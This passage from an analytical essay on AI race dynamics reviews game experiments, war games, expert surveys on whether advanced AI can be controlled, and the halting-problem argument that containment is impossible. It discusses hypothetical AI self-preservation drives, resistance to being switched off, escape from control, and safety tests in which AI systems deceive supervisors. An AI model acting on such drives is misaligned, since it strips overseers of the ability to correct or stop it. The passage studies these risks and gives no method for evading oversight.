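One laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is specifically about an AI race. Two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Software paired each participant with a stranger, and each played a company in a technology race.

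In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money that round; if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore always paid more within a round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

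Only the winner of a race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything she had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

If fear of disaster restrains people, they should choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk is higher. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was very close to zero. They had also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their conduct in the race, but it did not.

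The drop from 64% to 56% is weak evidence that danger affects players' choices. The researchers added the 10% version only after seeing their first results, and the drop is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Players also had good reason to be reckless at 10%, since mutual caution became the better deal only when the maximum risk exceeded 13%. Raising the maximum from 10% to 60% therefore turned mutual caution from the worse joint outcome into much the better one, but players' conduct changed by only eight percentage points.

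The opponent's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. But the researchers looked for this pattern after their main predictions had failed. In a second analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance for players who had themselves just played Safe (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that tended to play Unsafe throughout.

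The finding in the title is even less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This effect is just significant (p = 0.048) if the regression controls for the player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.11) if it doesn't. In the same regression, if a player had just chosen Unsafe, each step of lead instead raised the odds of choosing it again by roughly a fifth. Averaged over all situations, leaders were if anything slightly more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe. A more accurate title might be that falling behind makes cautious players less cautious.

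The researchers also worked out which strategies would survive if players copied whatever earned most. Always choosing Safe never survived, even when the maximum risk was 90%, because an opponent could choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that single Unsafe move carries a risk of only 10%. The strategy that survived at 90% was to start with Safe and then repeat the opponent's last move.

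AI companies probably watch and respond to each other in this way, and people also reciprocate in many other repeated games. But only winners suffered setbacks in the experiment, so a player could protect herself by deliberately coming second, which an AI company could not do. Participants also knew the exact odds, started level with their opponents, could not talk to each other or leave the race, and had at most a few pounds to lose. A chief executive has far more at stake, which could encourage caution, but investors may replace one who chooses to come second. It is therefore hard to guess whether companies would be more or less careful than these volunteers.

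### When the disaster is shared

Games with a shared disaster come closer in one respect, because loss of control over a superintelligence would harm everyone. The standard one comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The group's target is €120, half of their combined money. If the group reaches it, all six keep whatever they have not contributed. If the group falls short, they lose that money too, with a probability they know from the start.

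| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if all contribute equally and succeed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The pattern fits the formal prediction that lower confidence in control makes restraint easier. When the risk of loss was 10%, groups could expect to end up with more by keeping their money, and at 50% success and doing nothing were worth the same on average. Only the 90% version tests whether people cooperate when they clearly should. Success in that version was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups failed.

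A stated, undisputed and very high risk was enough for some groups but not others. The comparison is discouraging for AI, because nobody can say what the risk is and developers dispute it. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would be in the bottom row of the table. But the stakes also differ. Nobody in the laboratory could lose more than €40, while someone who expects to die in the catastrophe has a reason to hold back even if its chance is 10% or much lower.

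AI developers also have unequal resources, whereas Milinski's players all began with the same sum. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats the 90% game and compares it with groups whose members started with €20 to €60. As the title indicates, unequal players did not share the effort fairly. A developer that is behind might object to a pause that preserves the leader's advantage.

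The most important difference, though, is that players in the climate game can make up for one another. If one gives nothing, the others can still reach €120 by giving more, whereas a company that stops building AI can't make up for a rival that continues. The AI race is harder in this respect than the climate game, which half the groups lost.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but AI developers do not know how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

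*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

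When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups reached it. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other 4 still faced a risk of at least 80%. A spinning wheel then picked the threshold, and all 20 groups suffered the loss. They had contributed about 78 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew the threshold.

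This happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players contribute 135 chips between them, the last 15 chips cost you €6 and save you €15, so you buy them. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group already has more than 100 chips, one more chip lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to you, and the ordinary return of €0.05 brings your gain to €0.20. The ten players together gain €2, but an expensive chip costs you €1, so you leave it to someone else, and so does everyone else.

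If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 to the player who buys it. That covers the €1 cost only if R is below about 15.8. Theory therefore predicts a sudden change in conduct at that width, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested for it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each range:

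| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With any of the three wider ranges, only one group out of 30 reduced the risk at all, and only by 7 percentage points. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups.)

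Other experiments had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) report that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold and that groups generally did worse when it was uncertain. Dannenberg worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the wider literature and reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

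The results suggest that people who want to slow AI development should focus less on proving how terrible a loss of control would be and more on establishing when it would happen. Developers could all accept a proof that nobody can control superintelligence and still disagree about how close to it they can safely go. Each would be tempted to take one more profitable step that raised everyone's risk only slightly. Better tests of AI systems might not help until they were quite precise, since narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made no practical difference in the laboratory. Unlike AI developers, the students knew the limits of the range and that every value within it was equally likely.

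However, the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. It falls at 15.8 because players stood to lose €15. If the loss had been €95 or more, mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium even with the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, because they varied how certain the loss was but kept its average at €15. A developer who counts the death of everyone he knows among his losses may be well on the cooperative side of the line, while one who thinks mainly about the company's share price may not be. Even when restraint is an equilibrium, players can still fail to coordinate on it, as in Milinski's game.

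Players who knew the threshold used pledges to tell each other what they would do, but when the threshold was vague, they pledged more than they meant to give, hoping to encourage the others. Both failures in the 150-chip game began with a single player who contributed far less than promised. If public promises of restraint in AI work the same way, they mean little until developers agree on where the danger starts, and even then one broken promise may undo the rest.

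### Knowing what the others know

Von Wendt hopes that the danger of uncontrollable AI could become common knowledge. He draws on research by Julian De Freitas, Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and their colleagues, psychologists who study how people use common knowledge to coordinate.

In an experiment that Thomas, Pinker and two others published in 2014, each participant chose between working alone for a certain profit and trying to work with a partner for a larger one. The larger profit required both to choose working together, and a participant whose partner chose to work alone earned less than if she had done the same. The researchers varied what participants knew. With private knowledge, a participant knew the payoffs but had no reason to think that her partner did. With shared knowledge, both knew the payoffs, but neither was fully sure what the other knew about her knowledge. With common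 knowledge, a public announcement told both at once. More participants took the risk of working together with common knowledge than with private or shared knowledge.

This supports one step of von Wendt's argument. If two developers privately doubt that AI can be controlled, admitting this publicly and simultaneously could change what they do, even though neither would learn anything new about AI.

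But the experiment is an assurance game by design. Both partners wanted to work together and were unsure only whether the other would. If a developer is optimistic enough about control to be in a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge of the payoffs only makes it obvious to everyone that the rival will build. The laboratory announcement was also indisputably true, and participants had no motive to pretend they had not understood it. A company that says it doubts its ability to control AI may be sincere, or it may want its rivals to slow down. To create common knowledge of its doubts, it would have to do something that a company without doubts would lose too much by imitating.

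Talking can help even when players cannot prove what they say. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game similar to Milinski's in which players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected things to go. Groups did better because of this communication, even when their members came from different cultures. Players who were inclined to cooperate kept contributing for longer when their group was falling behind its target, but committed free riders did not change their behaviour. The paper concludes that climate negotiators may gain more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to win over sceptics.

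That advice makes sense for climate change, where willing countries can do more than their share, but it is less useful for AI because the developer who matters is the one who isn't persuaded. Communication might still keep worried developers from giving up on cooperation too early.

### War games

Participants in these experiments have only a few permitted moves. In a war game, players can also spy, bribe, form alliances, nationalise a company or propose a treaty, which makes the results more lifelike but much harder to interpret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising. Three of these researchers helped to design the exercise and ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024.

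A typical game has 8 to 12 players, in teams that represent the United States, China and large technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies on a prepared chart and can take two other actions of any kind, openly or in secret. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator decides what happens. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", the game's term for roughly AGI or something equally powerful. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

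A dice roll usually decides whether the final system is safe. Several teams often reach the goal on the same last turn, and each then rolls separately. If any roll fails, the game ends badly for everyone. This is closer to the real problem than Milinski's game, because a careful team can't compensate for a careless one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no percentages for how often teams cooperated, only verbal descriptions. They found that cooperation was difficult and usually came from governments, which took over companies or formed partnerships with them. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They put a lot of effort into telling governments how important AI safety was, but often neglected it in their own laboratories. The two states often began negotiating only when powerful AI was almost finished, and under that pressure they usually failed to find terms that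 satisfied both. Hasty agreements often broke down into cyberattacks or open conflict in the last minutes of the game.

Deception was also common, with most teams behaving properly in public and using underhand methods in private. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty that bars it from advancing the frontier until all the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing it.

Prospects were best when players recognised early how serious the danger was, built trust over several years of game time, and then agreed on treaties with strict verification. Recognising the danger early seems to have mattered mainly because it gave players time to build trust and agree on treaties. In some games, early concern faded, and teams that had taken strong action on safety at the start turned to other goals.

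The players knew about the risks. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. If knowing the danger were enough to stop a race, one would expect people like these to have stopped it more easily. But they were playing presidents and chief executives, and some may have raced because they thought such people would. To that extent, the games record what informed people expect of AI companies, which is worth knowing but is not evidence of what the companies will do.

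The results also call for caution because the same three people helped design the game, judged the moves and later pooled their recollections of it, and they had filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Some results follow from the rules. For instance, the game was designed so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early, and companies usually did. No team plays the investors, so a company that slows down does not have to justify the decision to the people who fund it. On the other hand, the teams are unequal, unlike the players in most of the laboratory games. The teams can also keep secrets, and they don't know the odds in advance.

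The dice rules also reflect the belief that control is not ready yet but may be possible, since a team that does more safety work can hope for a safer system. Players never have to decide what they would do if they became convinced that no amount of safety work could succeed, which is when the proposal to end the race through doubt should work best.

Running the games made the facilitators more afraid of war. The losing bloc often used military force to prevent the other from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each state its autonomy and its values, whoever builds the technology first. In the previous section's worked example, such a guarantee would make coming second less harmful, so a state would not need to trust its rival as much before it was willing to stop.

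## What experts believe about control, and what changes their minds

The formal models take each developer's confidence in control as given, and in the experiments the researchers usually told players the odds. Nobody knows the odds in AI development, so a lot depends on what people in the field believe. Surveys give some idea of these beliefs, but few include a direct question about whether people can control advanced AI, and academics are easier to survey than the staff of frontier developers.

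### A tool with an off switch, or an agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closest to asking about control. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. Of the 111 people in the sample, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

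Only 35% of the experts surveyed agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. While 51% expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. Those who expected tools, a view Field calls AI as a controllable tool, also tended to believe that people could always turn AIs off, to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and to want AGI soon. People with the opposite view, which Field calls AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

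The two views overlap a good deal. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The average ratings also differ more between professions on some statements than on others:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
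| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

All three groups are about equally inclined to expect AIs that want to survive, but they disagree much more about whether people could switch such an AI off anyway. But the survey presumably included only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since the first group's averages are all exact sevenths and the second's are exact fourteenths. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey.

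Field asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and only 23% knew scalable oversight that well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others.

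Field concludes that some scepticism about the risks may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, teaching people about that research would spread doubt about control. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and safety researchers know the terms because it is their job. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated is also fairly weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

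### How much risk, and how fast

AI Impacts has run a larger survey since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 (10%) responded. It then removed respondents it had invited by mistake.

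Respondents to the survey's best-known question estimated the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the previous round, and the average was 18%. About a quarter put the probability at 25% or more.

The rise from 5% to 10% may mean less than it seems. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted that October, each of the 2,778 respondents saw one of three versions of the question. Two versions had a median of 5%. The third asked about the same outcome when caused by human inability to control AI, and its median was already 10%. So researchers gave a higher probability to one cause of the disaster than to the disaster from any cause, which cannot be right. Their answers probably don't come from precise estimates. They also disagree widely.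 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) puts the middle 90% of the 2023 answers between 0% and 70%.

AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the December 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% between the two rounds.

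These answers look inconsistent with the earlier worked example, in which a chance of losing control just above 0.1% made mutual restraint preferable if the catastrophe was bad enough. Most of these researchers put the risk of something like extinction well above 0.1%, yet only a third want AI development to slow down. Perhaps the others think a slower pace would not reduce the risk, or would sacrifice too many benefits. The risk question also has no time limit, while the question about pace covers only five years. Researchers who believe in the danger therefore don't necessarily want to slow down.

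A common objection to the survey is that worried people are more likely to fill it in. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, that 15% of those invited took part, and that 95% of people who started reached the end. The best evidence against the objection is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This also complicates Field's result, because it suggests people can take the danger seriously without knowing the arguments for it.

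AI Impacts knows least about researchers at frontier developers, whose beliefs matter most to the proposal. It thinks they are probably under-represented in its sample because these companies publish less and less at the venues it draws from.

Newer polls are smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to cover the same poll and puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half. Thirty percent of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. That looks like a shift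 since December 2024, but the questions differ, and 103 people are too few to establish one.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence was very weak and a third group would not guess.

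Experts also worry about many risks besides loss of control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, each of 272 experts named the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts rated competition between developers among the most severe risks. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher who worries mostly about misuse may want careful people to control AI, and so may support racing to build it.

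### Whether a proof could settle it

A proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable would make researchers' opinions matter less. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), is the best-known attempt. It relies on the halting problem, a 1930s result about the limits of computers.

The halting problem is to find one method that always correctly predicts whether a program will finish or run for ever, for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, we could use it to write a program that reads the text of another program and predicts whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Our program would then run for ever if the prediction was yes, and stop if it was no. If we gave our program its own text, it would do the opposite of whatever the method predicted,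 so the method would be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether there could be a general test for harm, and argue as follows.

1. Suppose there is a test that takes any program and any state of the world, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, somewhere it can affect nothing else, and harms people if T finishes.
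3. The new program harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. The test for harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I. Since T and I could be anything, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such test.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. To decide whether the new program is dangerous, the test would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

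Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to containment. A guard that blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one run would need the impossible test. They assume a superintelligence could run any program a computer can, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require the guard to simulate the superintelligence, which they call "theoretically (and practically) infeasible".

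The proof's steps are valid, but none of them depends on the system being intelligent, so the proof applies equally to ordinary software. Similar reasoning shows that no perfect virus detector can exist, yet people still run computers safely most of the time.

The usual reply is that the theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but a developer needs to be sure only about the one she builds. She can choose a design that makes proof possible, as engineers did when they proved in 2009 that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. A guard can also block any program it can't certify. It will then reject many harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't prevent it from rejecting every harmful one.

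The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help today's developers much. The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel had an exact specification, whereas nobody has an exact definition of harm to people. The engineers also wrote the kernel with proof in mind, and it has only several thousand lines of code. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and its developers can't say what most of them do. If the system keeps learning or helps to design its successor, the proof must cover whatever it becomes. A guard that refused everything it could not certify would probably reject every general agent that companies are now racing to build.

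It might still approve many narrow tools, because developers can specify what those tools should do. So the theorem does not show that superintelligence is impossible to control in principle. The difficulties with verification support the weaker belief that methods of control are not ready yet, and give some reason to prefer tools whose behaviour people can specify.

Yampolskiy's case is broader and less formal. In his 2020 paper on controllability, he distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when this is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes him to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided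 that he needs exercise. The car becomes less likely to do something stupid at each step, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both safety and full control.

He also describes a paradox in which someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. This shows that complete obedience is impossible, but that is also true for soldiers, and armies still function. The paradox does not rule out an AI that people can correct and switch off, which is what developers need.

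A better argument is that control has to last. If a system has a 1% chance of escaping control each year, it has about a 50% chance of escaping within 70 years. Yampolskiy holds that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system much more intelligent than they are, so they could not keep the risk at zero. The argument would be decisive if any failure were fatal and the annual risk could not fall. Both assumptions are disputed, since people might catch most failures in time and research might reduce the risk from year to year.

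Yampolskiy cites *Unprovability of Friendly AI* by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Doubts about proving safety evidently did not keep Legg from joining the race to build advanced AI. Such doubts need not deter a developer, who can think safety is unprovable and still expect to achieve it.

### Whether arguments change minds

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates asked for their views and presented the main arguments about risk, including the alignment problem and the idea that an AI would have reasons to resist being switched off. Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them again. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their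 beliefs.

That is a large effect for one conversation, and ChatGPT can't have caused it, because it came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But there was no comparison group, and "a lasting effect" could mean anything from slightly more interest in the subject to a complete change of mind. Few of the people Gates wrote to agreed to an interview. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it should not have especially attracted worried people, but Gates thinks the low response produced an unusually friendly sample. Friendly people may be more inclined to tell an interviewer that the interview mattered.

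Field tested whether written arguments would change participants' beliefs by giving each person one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, one was a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers found Russell the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their beliefs measurably more than the others. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Participants also had little time to reconsider their views of the field, since the consent form promised less than five minutes of reading.

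More time does not necessarily help, though. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 worried participants were all experts, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. They exchanged arguments and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

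The exchange hardly narrowed this gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". Each side had heard the other's arguments at length, so the disagreement probably comes from different starting assumptions about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires, rather than from missing information.

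They agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. For these sceptics, the question was partly when the danger would come. Forecasters whose dates for it differ by decades or centuries would have trouble agreeing on when to stop, like the players in the threshold experiments who did not know where the danger began.

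The difference between Gates's result and the institute's may come from the participants. Many of Gates's researchers had probably given the subject little thought, while the institute chose people who already held strong and opposite views. The leaders of frontier developers are more like the institute's participants, since most of them have argued about AI risk for years. Arguments about control are therefore more likely to influence students, new employees and officials than the people who decide how fast a company develops AI. Even this influence depends on people without settled views coming to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event already put the risk at 50.5% on average before anyone spoke, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

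### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

The balance of opinion inside a company can change because of who joins or leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of all qualified researchers doubt that AGI can be controlled, and doubters are a third as likely as other researchers to work for a frontier developer. Then only a quarter of the developer's researchers will be doubters. People who work there will hear mostly confident opinions and may take this as evidence that control is achievable. A campaign that made doubters less willing to work there would leave the remaining staff more confident on average, though the company might also find it harder to hire.

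The available evidence suggests that selection is more complicated, because some people who think the danger is very great still work at frontier developers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These individuals chose to speak, and many of them work in safety teams, so their views are weak evidence of what the average employee believes.

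The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". In a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, he said that he would leave DeepMind if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the series, contrasts him with Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative, since it found people through its own contacts.

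If Nanda's reasoning is common, whether a researcher stays depends more on her opinion of her own work than on her estimate of the danger. A researcher who thinks control is not ready yet has a good reason to stay, because she can help make it ready there, while one who thinks it is impossible in principle has no such reason. Frontier developers would then keep many employees who hold the first belief and lose those who hold the second, which may partly explain why the doubts they express are nearly always about whether control is ready, not whether it is possible.

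People's expectations of how powerful AI will become may also affect where they choose to work. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than frontier staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Someone who expects little from AI has little reason to fear it or to join a race to build it. Frontier developers may therefore attract people who take both its potential benefits and its dangers more seriously than academics do.

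*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the AI company leaders Altman, Amodei and Musk have all cited a chance of catastrophe of about 10–25%, and that their companies went on developing AI without slowing down. They may still have been sincere, since even a pessimist may build AI if he expects his rivals to build it anyway. An outsider therefore can't learn much about a company's beliefs from its leaders' statements, and even knowing what those leaders believe wouldn't help much in predicting what the company will do.

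The same gap between belief and action exists outside the companies. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes AI researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". A researcher who stops working on AI loses her income while the field carries on without her, so her inaction may show only that she sees no useful way to act.

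### The charge against safety research

People like Nanda may stay because they believe their work helps, but some critics say that safety research keeps the race going. They argue that it makes control look achievable, which reassures investors, officials and developers, and that it gives worried people a respectable reason to work for a frontier developer. Some safety research also improves products. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop the method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and that method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

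In Field's first survey, only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and industry staff disagreed most strongly. This fits the charge that safety research does not slow AI development, since one might expect more complaints from the people affected if it did.

In the worked example, when control has an 80% chance of success, two developers can agree to stop, and each gets 0. When it has a 95% chance, both build and each gets −5. Safety research that raised the chance from 80% to 95% would therefore leave both worse off if they would otherwise have stopped. But if they would have built anyway, it would improve each developer's payoff from −20 to −5. Let r be the probability that they would have stopped without the research. Each developer's expected payoff without it is −20(1 − r), which is worse than −5 whenever r is below 75%. So with these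 invented numbers, real progress on safety helps unless the developers were already at least 75% likely to stop.

Research can do harm when it makes developers more confident of control without making control more likely. If they come to believe that control has a 95% chance while the true figure is still 80%, they will build, with an expected payoff of −20, and any chance that they would have stopped is lost. The charge is therefore strongest against research that makes a system look safer than it is, such as training that removes the visible signs of a problem but not its cause.

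Defenders of safety research can answer that it is also the main source of doubt. Safety researchers run the tests in which AI systems deceive their supervisors or escape their restrictions, and without those tests developers would have less reason to worry. In Field's survey, the people who knew most about scalable oversight trusted the off switch least, which would be surprising if studying control methods made people complacent about them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano himself now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

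Critics can reply that safety researchers may draw different conclusions from their work than executives or ministers do, because the researchers see how much remains unsolved while the others see that the company has a large safety team. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports the defenders, since firms in it find it easier to keep to a safe pace when safety research is fast. But those firms know exactly how far safety research has got, which a minister can't tell from the number of safety staff.

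## What the companies did under competition, from 2015 to mid-2026

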